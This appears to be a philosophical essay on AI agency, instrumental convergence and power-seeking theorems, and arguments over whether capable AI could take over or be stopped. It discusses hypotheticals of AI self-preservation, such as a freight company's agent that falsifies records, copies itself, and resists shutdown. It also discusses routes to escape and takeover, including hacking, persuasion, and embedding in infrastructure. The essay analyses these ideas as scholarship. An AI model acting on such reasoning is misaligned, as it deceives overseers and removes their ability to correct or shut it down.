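Someone who agrees with Noë could reply that talk of a machine's goals is a figure of speech. The best-known answer is Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Somebody playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from the electric currents in its chips, but that would take far too long. It is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and has noticed the undefended queen.

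List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. On this definition, a chess program has goals whatever happens inside it. Dennett could therefore attribute goals to machines and still think human dependence on them was the greater danger.

One objection is that Dennett makes having goals depend on what an observer finds convenient. List therefore treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. If engineers cannot explain what a system does without mentioning its goals, they have good reason to think that it really has some.

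Another objection is that an AI system is only an algorithm. In reply, List cites Dennett's observation that a person consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts ruled out agency, humans would not be agents either.

Language models may give inconsistent answers when users rephrase a question, which is more troubling because it suggests that they may lack the stable inner states that beliefs and goals require. Whether they do is largely an empirical question, according to List, who follows the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann. The answer matters a great deal for the fear of rogue agents, because a system whose goal changed with the wording of each request could do some harm but could not sustain a plan against people for months. Ward's definition accounts for this by treating agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more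 robustly it adapts its behaviour, across a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. By this definition, a chess program has little agency because it can only play chess, and a language model may have little because irrelevant details in a request can disrupt its behaviour.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, goes further and divides agency into five abilities, each of which comes in degrees:

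- Goal-directedness is the tendency to aim for certain states in many situations and to restore them after a disturbance. Bacteria and chess programs have it, but pocket calculators do not.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without a prompt. At higher levels it also includes learning about the world and developing goals that the designer did not intend, so Dung uses the word more broadly than the Knight Institute essay does.
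- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a person carrying out the actions.
- Planning is the ability to take steps now that pay off only later.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, which probably requires reflecting on those reasons and then endorsing or rejecting them.

Dung also distinguishes habit from having goals in a stronger sense. A creature of habit has learned that a certain action tends to work out well, while a creature with goals in this sense represents the outcome itself and picks the action most likely to bring it about. Psychologists can test for this in animals, for example by teaching a rat to press a lever for food and then making that food repulsive to it. A rat that acts out of habit keeps pressing, while one that acts to get the food presses much less. Researchers can run similar tests on a machine, or inspect how it selects its actions.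 They can therefore investigate whether a machine has goals even if they have no idea whether it feels anything.

None of Dung's five abilities requires consciousness, and an agent could get them from evolution, a designer or some other source. Noë could object that this definition assumes what it needs to prove, because it rules out any special status for living things from the start. Dung defends the definition as useful. Consciousness is so hard to detect that if agency depended on it, nobody could agree on which things were agents. And if only living things could be agents by definition, a machine that behaved exactly like a human in every situation would not be one, which Dung finds implausible. This defence seems right if the aim is to predict what a machine will do, but less clearly right if the aim is to decide whether the machine matters morally.

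### Six test cases

The five meanings are easier to tell apart in particular cases. Some of the entries below are uncertain, and philosophers disagree about several of them.

| Case | Acts unsupervised? | Has a goal? | Has a final goal nobody chose? | Has welfare interests? | Is conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, during a game | Yes | No | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
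| Guided missile | Yes, after launch | Yes, until impact | Not normally | No | No |
| Business corporation | Only through people | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Almost certainly not |
| People who use contraception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model agent with long-term memory | Often | Probably | Possibly | Disputed | Doubtful |

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees and turns the heating back on when somebody opens a window. It maintains a state against disturbances, so it comes close to having a goal in Dung's minimal sense. But Dung also requires that talk of goals help to predict or explain what a thing does, and here it is enough to know that the switch closes below 20 degrees. Chai and Railton similarly think that a motion-activated light switch has hardly any agency. They attribute more agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, checks for dust and starts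 itself when there is too much.

A chess program is an opponent in an ordinary sense, because it works toward the outcome the other player is trying to prevent. But its goal concerns only the pieces on the board, so it does nothing to stop a losing player from resigning.

A heat-seeking missile follows a fighter jet through every turn, and the pilot has good reason to treat it as an enemy, wherever its goal came from. But whoever fired it wants the jet destroyed, so in this case Noë is right that the machine's intentions are a person's intentions. If the missile instead turns towards an airliner that nobody wants destroyed, it pursues the new target just as efficiently, and for half a minute it has a goal that no human shares. It is not a rogue agent, because this goal will not outlast the flight, and the missile cannot make plans, deceive its operators or copy itself. Still, the case shows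 that a machine's goal can differ from everybody's intentions without the machine being alive.

The contraception case shows how a lasting goal of this kind can arise. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more surviving descendants, but it gave people a desire for sex, affection and the company of children, which used to produce descendants fairly reliably. Contraception lets people have sex and affection without having children. A couple who use it may understand evolution perfectly well and still not care about leaving as many descendants as possible. A process that selects for one thing can therefore produce agents that want something else. The living organisms that Noë gives as examples of things with real interests all came from such a process.

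The analogy with AI training is limited because developers can test their systems and retrain them if they find a problem, whereas evolution could not inspect a human brain or start again. Whether training can instil drives as strong as those evolution gave animals is a separate question. The contraception case shows that agents can acquire final goals that nobody chose, but it doesn't show that trained machines usually will.

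Philosophers disagree most openly about corporations. Chai and Railton regard them as artificial agents whose goals can't be reduced to those of their members. A corporation can outlive everyone who works for it, and it can be politically neutral even if all its employees have political views. Courts can fine it or break it up without assuming it has a unified mind or moral feelings.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, instead compare a corporation to a marionette. A puppet's behaviour can be complicated, but the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about each movement explain that movement. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and does so because of beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore consider Microsoft's desires a useful fiction.

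The fear of rogue agents does not depend on who is right about this. A tobacco company may go on selling cigarettes for decades even if many of its employees privately wish it would stop. A machine might similarly have a lasting goal that few of the people involved would endorse. But a corporation can act only through people, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An AI agent that could do the work itself would not depend on people in this way.

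### An agent that keeps notes

The language-model agent is the most important case because it is the closest to what companies now sell. A language model by itself only produces text in response to text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss "language agents", which add a memory and a planning routine. Their main example is the group of agents that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent has a file of English sentences that records its observations and goals. Each night, it uses a language model to turn its long-term goals and important memories into a plan for the next day.

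One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them all, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has beliefs and desires according to most philosophical theories of belief and desire. One of the more demanding theories, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, requires inner states that have meaning, cause behaviour, and roughly follow common-sense rules, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. The sentences in the agent's file meet all three conditions. Theories based only on how something tends to behave are easier to satisfy. The main exceptions are theories that tie belief or desire to conscious experience, such as the view that wanting something to be true means being disposed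 to take pleasure in the thought that it is true.

This is a good argument that a language agent can have a goal, but it does not show that the agent can have one nobody chose, because a human wrote the sentence about the party. However, the goals of agents in Smallville can change over time, and the agents use the language model to draw general conclusions about their own values and relationships, which they add to the file. Suppose a company's agent wrote in its notes that projects fail when people interrupt them, and that it should therefore avoid interruptions. The next morning it would read this as a settled aim and plan accordingly. It would then have an aim that nobody chose, which could last as long as the file.

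A company can at least find and delete a goal written in plain English. But the language model that reads the notes may have goals too, and these would be much harder to find. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the possibility that the language model has its own goals and controls the agent. They think the case for real beliefs and desires is much weaker for language models than for language agents. If they are wrong about this, an AI system still has desires, but it is the language model rather than the agent whose notes people can read.

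### Which meaning the fear requires

We can see what the fear depends on by removing features one at a time from the freight company's rogue agent, which falsified records to make costs look low. Without consciousness, it would still falsify the records. Without welfare interests, it would still copy itself to other computers, because shutdown might not be bad for the agent but would leave nothing to keep the recorded costs low.

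Other features also matter. An agent with no goals might still make mistakes in the accounts, but it would not hide them. If its goal lasted only until the end of each working day, it would have no reason to prepare copies for the next one. If the managers had wanted false records, this would be ordinary fraud using a new tool. And if a manager had to approve each payment, the agent would do less damage, unless it could deceive the manager.

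The fear therefore requires lasting goals that guide what a machine does and that its makers and users did not choose or would not endorse. To be dangerous, the machine must also be able to act on those goals. Dung similarly lists goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning as the abilities that matter for existential risk. The role of reflection is unclear, because a machine that could reconsider its goals might be less predictable but also less inclined to seek power.

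The unwanted goal can be just a means to a final goal. The freight company could give its agent exactly the final goal it intended, and the agent could still resist being switched off because it cannot cut costs while it is off. So even if Noë is right that every machine's final goals come from people, the fear would still apply.

Consciousness and welfare matter mainly for the separate question of what people owe to machines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an entity may have welfare interests without being conscious. For example, someone's life can get better during a dreamless sleep if something they want comes true. They also say it would clearly be wrong to press a button that wins you ten dollars but tortures a person in a video, even if there is a 90 percent chance that the "person" is a robotic dummy. They think it is reasonable to be at least 10 percent confident that some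 existing AI systems have wellbeing. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have any experiences.

If some machines have welfare interests, controlling them becomes harder to justify. Ward argues that it might be ethically untenable to seek control over AI systems that count as persons. The freight company's managers might then hesitate to delete the agent that was ruining them, though an agent that felt nothing could ruin them in the same way.

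## When a machine's goals would set it against people

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a sufficiently capable machine could come into conflict with humanity even if its only goal seemed harmless, such as counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island. It would still have reasons, he argues, to gather resources and to remove anything that might stop it.

This argument does not depend on machines hating people. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) think that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question, and would rather ask what a system is trying to achieve, what it can do, and whether people can still intervene. They add that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

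Bostrom's argument combines two theses. The first, orthogonality, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, help achieve almost any final goal. If both are true, people cannot count on a very intelligent machine to have sensible goals, but they can still predict some of what it will do.

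### Can a very intelligent machine have a stupid goal?

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of this skill and use all of it to calculate more digits of pi. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, a view that would support Bostrom's thesis. The thesis would still hold if Hume were wrong, as long as a machine could have a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommend.

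He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and planning is the skill that would make a machine dangerous.

A common objection is that the argument assumes a machine that understands people well enough to defeat them, yet cannot grasp or respond to the reasons against doing so. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this the wise fool problem. Even existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements.

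The usual reply is that understanding a reason differs from caring about it. A fraudster, for example, generally knows why fraud is wrong. This reply seems right, but the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. A machine that learned human moral concepts from human writing may well have picked up some human concerns too.

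### Why a machine might resist shutdown

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence using the example of a chess robot, which he chose because it sounds harmless. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he writes that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess once it is off.

The robot would also protect its goal. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), it would resist being made to care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions. A system that had become very poor, for example, might accept payment to change its goals so that it promoted somebody's products.

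Bostrom's list of convergent goals contains staying in operation, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Even a machine with a modest final goal may pursue them. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paper clips could make them and then use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is less useful than the last, but the machine has a reason to continue as long as checking has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

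He also lists situations in which the goals matter less. A machine with good advisers may not need more intelligence of its own, and one that faces equally powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy.

Even without knowing a machine's goals, we can estimate how likely it is to prefer staying on to being switched off. Suppose it can let people switch it off, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and choose between outcomes B and C. We don't know how it ranks the three outcomes, so we treat all six possible rankings as equally likely. A comes first in two of them (ABC and ACB). In the other four, B or C comes first, and the machine must stay on to get it. The probability that it prefers to stay on is therefore two in three.

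If staying on gives a machine n outcomes to choose from and being off gives it only one, it prefers to stay on n times in n + 1. With 10 outcomes that is about 91 percent, and with 99 it is 99 percent. The machine doesn't need to fear death for this to hold, or even be very good at getting what it wants. The proportions would be the same if it picked at random among all the outcomes it considered good enough.

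This argument assumes that every ranking is equally likely. It also depends on how one counts outcomes, since one could divide "off" into a hundred slightly different states. Both points are discussed in the objections below.

### What the theorems prove

The best-known general result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains it in detail. In Turner's model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The power of a state is roughly the reward the agent could expect to collect from there onwards if it acted as well as possible, averaged over the different rewards it might care about.

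To make claims about "most" goals, Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many shufflings favour each action. Suppose the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures available after another. They prove that at least as many shufflings favour the first action as favour the second. An agent that is off stays in a single state forever, so fewer shufflings usually favour shutdown, as with A, B and C.

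They also conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but the theorem does not establish this.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a more general version. His agent faces any finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. It gives each outcome a value and chooses the option with the highest expected value, the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. Because nobody knows those values, Tarsney treats every outcome as equally likely to be a favourite and allows any set of values except complete indifference to what happens.

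Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about. If one position lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent with random values is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk of something it dislikes to get there. Staying on roughly fits this description, because an agent that is on can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were off.

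However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what an unknown agent will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent veto one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25 percent, leaving the others at about 8 percent each.

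An agent that would be happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the veto, which guarantees it a good result, while the other position leaves an 8 percent chance of the bad one. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the other position, which gives it a 25 percent chance of that outcome, compared with 11 percent under the veto. Which position gives an agent more power, in a useful sense, depends on which outcomes it wants.

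An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent of this type would want such power, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt meant giving up a great deal. But in a world like ours, even the most powerful person cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking power means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that in such a world, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what an agent will do.

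### Is power worth pursuing?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that defenders of instrumental convergence assume that if power, technology and resources are useful to *have*, it is rational to *pursue* them. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a superintelligence that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to build an empire first.

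One could reply that acquiring power would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks are small means assuming something about what the agent wants. This answer is only partly convincing, because some drawbacks, such as the risk of failure, shrink as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

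Gallow also calculates what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. If it makes a single choice between two actions, it is as likely to prefer either one, so nothing converges at all. With three or more actions or a series of choices, he finds three biases:

- The agent tends to choose actions that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by squaring the probability of each possible result, adding the squares and taking the square root. The measure is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.32 for ten equally likely results. A gamble over many results averages good and bad ones and so usually comes out as middling, while a certain result has a better chance of being the best thing on offer.
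- It tends to keep its current desires, as Bostrom predicted.
- It tends to choose actions that give it more choices later, for much the same reason that the machine in the small example stays on.

He does not find a general bias towards survival or resources. In his example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing leads to more choices.

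The example is clever but somewhat artificial, because in it staying safe means never making another choice. In most real situations, an agent that stays safe has more choices later, so the bias towards choices and the goal of survival usually favour the same actions.

Gallow also warns that an action can be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be unlikely, and this warning is harder to answer. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Even if an agent were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might be very unlikely to do either.

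Tarsney answers that the exact probability matters less when so much is at stake, and that a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but neither he nor Gallow has shown that the probability for an actual machine would be anywhere near 50 percent.

Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping one's goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue it. One reader replies that people will probably build machines that protect their own goals anyway, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful machines that are not.

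### Would a machine pursue power to the point of catastrophe?

Thorstad's 2026 paper divides the argument further. He distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

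Each claim is stronger than the one before, and the fear of rogue agents depends on the last one. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law. Nearly everyone seeks some money or influence, but far fewer would commit a serious crime to get it, and very few want to rule the world.

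A machine's goals could be imperfect without being nearly this bad. A machine that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow anyone. Thorstad argues that defenders must show why a machine would care so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that it would accept the loss of humanity's future.

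Thorstad doubts that the theorems can show this. They count what an agent would do if its values were shuffled, but the agent acts on the values it has. He would, for example, much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he gives these two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most of the shuffled versions of him would be criminals. His upbringing and his ability to learn nevertheless made him likely to be honest, and something similar could be true of a well-trained machine.

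He also questions whether the number of futures open to a machine predicts what it will do. Suppose engineers replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine could never leave and where it could only count sheep in different ways. Dreamland offers more futures than staying in the world does, so by Turner's method most agents should go there. If they would, people have an easy way to make machines safe. If they would not, because their goals barely distinguish one way of counting sheep from another, then the number of futures is not a good guide to what machines will do.

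The best reply to the Dreamland puzzle is probably to set aside the counting and look at the goals people actually give machines. A freight company's agent cannot cut costs from Dreamland, and a medical agent cannot cure anyone there. Most useful tasks concern the outside world, so they give a machine a reason to stay in it and usually a reason to seek more resources. This claim is narrower than those of the theorems, but it does not assume that a machine's goals are random.

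Defenders can also accept the bank robbery example but point out that Thorstad's scruples come from his human nature and upbringing. A machine will have scruples only if its training instils them, and they must be strong enough to outweigh what it could gain from power. Thorstad thinks this requirement is fairly easy to meet. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. But a correct answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a real opportunity and nobody watching.

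Tarsney considers machines that simply dislike seeking power. He thinks that if we know nothing about a machine, it is no more likely to have this dislike than to be attracted to power, so it would still be more likely to seek power than not. But developers know something about their machines, and they are trying to produce the dislike. Tarsney is unsure how difficult that will be.

Thorstad seems right that the theorems do not establish his third claim. The first claim is hard to deny, at least for lasting goals about the outside world, and the second is plausible for agents that see an easy way to gain power. How far an agent would go depends on what else it cares about, its chance of success and what it would lose by failing. Training largely determines what it cares about. The other two factors depend on how much more capable it is than the people who might stop it.

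### Why the stronger side might stop trading

One agent can have more power without another having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so polite that any of them could get a different topping by asking for it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot prevent it. *Summary of the sequence* describes computer experiments in which agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete unless the researchers made an effort to align those goals.

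People often have opposed interests, and they mostly trade and obey the law anyway. A baker and her landlord both want the same £2,000 a month, but neither attacks the other, because an attack might fail, the police would come, and both would lose a useful arrangement. They don't have to like each other or share any values for this to hold.

Bostrom warns against trusting a superintelligence that cooperates with people only because doing so serves its goal. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate for as long as that produces the most digits. If it ever expected destroying humanity to produce more, it would do so immediately, because it never valued cooperation for its own sake.

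In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein treat the problem as a game between people and AI systems with different goals. People can leave the systems alone or attack them by switching them off or retraining them. The systems can leave people alone or attack them by taking away their power. The numbers below are only illustrative. The first in each pair is what people get and the second is what the systems get.

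| | Machines leave people alone | Machines attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave machines alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side is peaceful, attacking gets it 5 instead of 3, and if the other side attacks, it gets 1 instead of 0. Both therefore attack and get 1, although both would get 3 if neither attacked. This prisoner's dilemma arises from the machines' goals and their vulnerability to shutdown, without malice on either side.

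Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. This would let people and machines trade. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 6 for each side, each would do better to keep the peace with a peaceful partner than to attack it. Each would still do better to attack if it expected the other to attack, so both would need some confidence in each other, which many small deals could build over time. A mere promise to treat the machines kindly would do less, because they would have little reason to believe it.

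The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009). He compares humans in a world of far more capable machines to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need neighbours who respect property, whether or not those neighbours share their values. Hanson thinks people could live well for a long time in a world they barely understand if the machines use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves.

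A rough calculation shows when this protection fails. Suppose that the machines would have 60 percent of the world's resources under peace, that fighting a war would lose them the equivalent of 20 percent whatever the result, and that the winner takes everything. War is worth it for them only if their chance of winning is above 80 percent. If they become so capable that they would lose just 5 percent by fighting, they need only a 65 percent chance. But if they already owned 95 percent of everything, even a certain victory with that 5 percent loss would gain them nothing.

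Hanson's retirees are safest in this last case, where the machines are already rich and robbing people takes more effort than it is worth. But as the effort needed to rob them approaches zero, even the last 5 percent becomes worth taking.

Machines could gain from trading with people and still gain more by taking what they own. Economists often point out that trade helps both sides even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because it frees her to spend more time on surgery. But the secretary's office may be worth more to her than his typing. Similarly, if machines could use farmland and electricity far more productively than people do, the gains from human labour might be small compared with the gains from taking those resources.

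History gives some support to both views. Rich countries rarely seize the savings of foreign pensioners, although they easily could. But the United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them when settlers wanted the land, and property law among the settlers survived. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest if machines cannot easily separate the laws that protect people from those that protect the machines themselves.

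The machines' decision would also depend on whether they had rivals. A single dominant system could break its agreements with people without worrying about its reputation. If there were many systems with different goals, each might fear that the others would break their agreements with it next, though they might also agree to divide up what people own.

### Is intelligence the same as power?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine could win a conflict with people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can limit a system's power even if they cannot limit its intelligence. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people with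 simple automated tools at predicting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* raises similar doubts about an argument it otherwise calls suggestive. Money, allies, legal authority and control of land all help in gaining power, and a new machine may have none of them. The machine's opponents will have AI systems of their own, so comparing it to an unaided human is misleading. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Nobody, however intelligent, can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and nobody knows how much room for improvement there is in war or politics.

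By late 2026 there is much better evidence about what AI can do. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that the company took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked for about 880,000 hours in total, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 440 years.

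After this, it is no longer reasonable to say that AI systems cannot produce important new ideas, or that large numbers of them cannot work together on a hard problem. Once somebody starts them, they can also work so quickly that a government needing a week to notice a problem and call a meeting would be too late to interrupt such a project.

Mathematics is nevertheless unusually well suited to machines. A computer can check each step of a proof, a failed attempt has almost no consequences, and no one is trying to make the proof fail. In October, OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. A success rate of around 9 percent is excellent in mathematics,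 but it would not be enough for someone plotting a coup, who would be imprisoned after the early failures.

Politics and war also give slow and ambiguous feedback. A politician may not learn for years whether a promise won an election, and a general cannot run the same battle a thousand times to see which plan works. Opponents hide information and change their behaviour when they realise what is happening. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb solved very hard problems, but politicians and officers decided how to use it.

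Some limits on prediction come from the world rather than from the thinker. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The extra day can save many lives, but it is only one day, and there is little reason to expect elections or wars to be easier to predict than storms.

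Other routes to power look more like mathematics, and these seem the most worrying. Computer hacking gives quick, clear feedback because an attempt to enter a system either works or fails. In November, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents guided by human experts had taken weeks to find two weaknesses in an old form of RSA, a widely used encryption method, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). Parts of weapons design may be similar, although somebody would still have to build and test the weapons. A machine that was no better than people at politics might still steal money or disable power grids, and it could hire people for tasks it couldn't do itself.

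Skill in mathematics is fairly good evidence of skill in planning and programming, but weak evidence of skill in leading an army or a political party. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly distinguish intelligence from power, but this difference protects people only as long as people withhold power from intelligent machines. An agent with access to a company's accounts and computers already has some power.

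### Could people stop it in time?

The last objection is that people would have many chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it in three steps:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy, to let it near weapons of mass destruction, and not to shut it down.
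3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

Some argue that people can prevent an existential catastrophe by making the right decisions. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent and tamper-proof computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice that a machine was exterminating them and turn the computers off.

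Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists offer little hope of stopping it. Without anyone's permission, it could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and break into military networks. It would expect people to try to switch it off, so it could copy itself to many places beforehand or become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do enormous damage.

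These replies rely heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which makes such a machine better than people at hacking and persuasion. A real machine may not outdo people in every domain at once, and being better than people at persuasion may not be enough to persuade a general. Machines' dependence on human workers, which Blake Richards and others pointed to, also remains a real constraint for now.

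Stopping earlier would be safer, but people would have to recognise a dangerous machine before finishing it, and then agree not to finish it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either would happen. New abilities often surprise a system's developers, and researchers still understand little of how these systems work inside. In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, but none did.

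The argument shows that a takeover by machines is not inevitable. It is a much weaker reason for confidence, because people may have a chance to stop a takeover and not take it. The off switch works best while a machine is still weak, but that is also when people have the least reason to use it. A company that sees the first signs of trouble in a profitable agent may reasonably think that the signs are ambiguous, and that a competitor will sell a similar agent if it does not.

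## The claim that such machines will never exist

People who believe dangerous machines are impossible make one of two claims. Some hold that no machine will ever be as intelligent as a human. Others accept that one might be, but think it would have no urge to oppose anyone, because evolution gave people that urge and no engineer would add it to a computer. If either claim is true, the fear of rogue agents is unfounded.

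### Is the mind too complex to copy?

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most uncompromising version of the first claim. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), first published in 2022, argues that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. A University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), contrasted the book with Elon Musk's forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2025. The release said this would not happen, "not by 2025, not ever". The first half of that prediction was correct, since 2025 passed without AI surpassing human intelligence.

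The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument. Slightly simplified, it has four premises:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a human is to emulate that system in software.
3. To emulate a system, a computer needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
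4. No such model of a complex system is possible.

The conclusion is that no machine will ever match human intelligence, let alone exceed it.

A complex system, in this technical sense, keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. The weather is one such system, and forecasters can model it only partially. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) think that computers can at best model the mind partially too. In their view, faster computers would not help, because they would still lack a good enough model to run.

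Their latest paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), defends the fourth premise with the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The paper borrows the example of a gamble that is not ergodic. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so a large crowd of players gains 5 percent a round. But a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £90. After 100 rounds with as many wins as losses, that player has about 50p. By then the crowd's expected average is about £13,000, with nearly all the money held by a few lucky players.

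Machine learning also relies on averages. Training adjusts a system until its average error on a set of examples is low, but this predicts low error on new cases only if they resemble those examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their world keep changing in ways that break this condition, so no set of examples will ever be adequate.

The gamble is easy to model with arithmetic, so a non-ergodic process can still be described mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems are not this simple. They are right, but their case then depends on how irregular human life is, which is a matter of degree.

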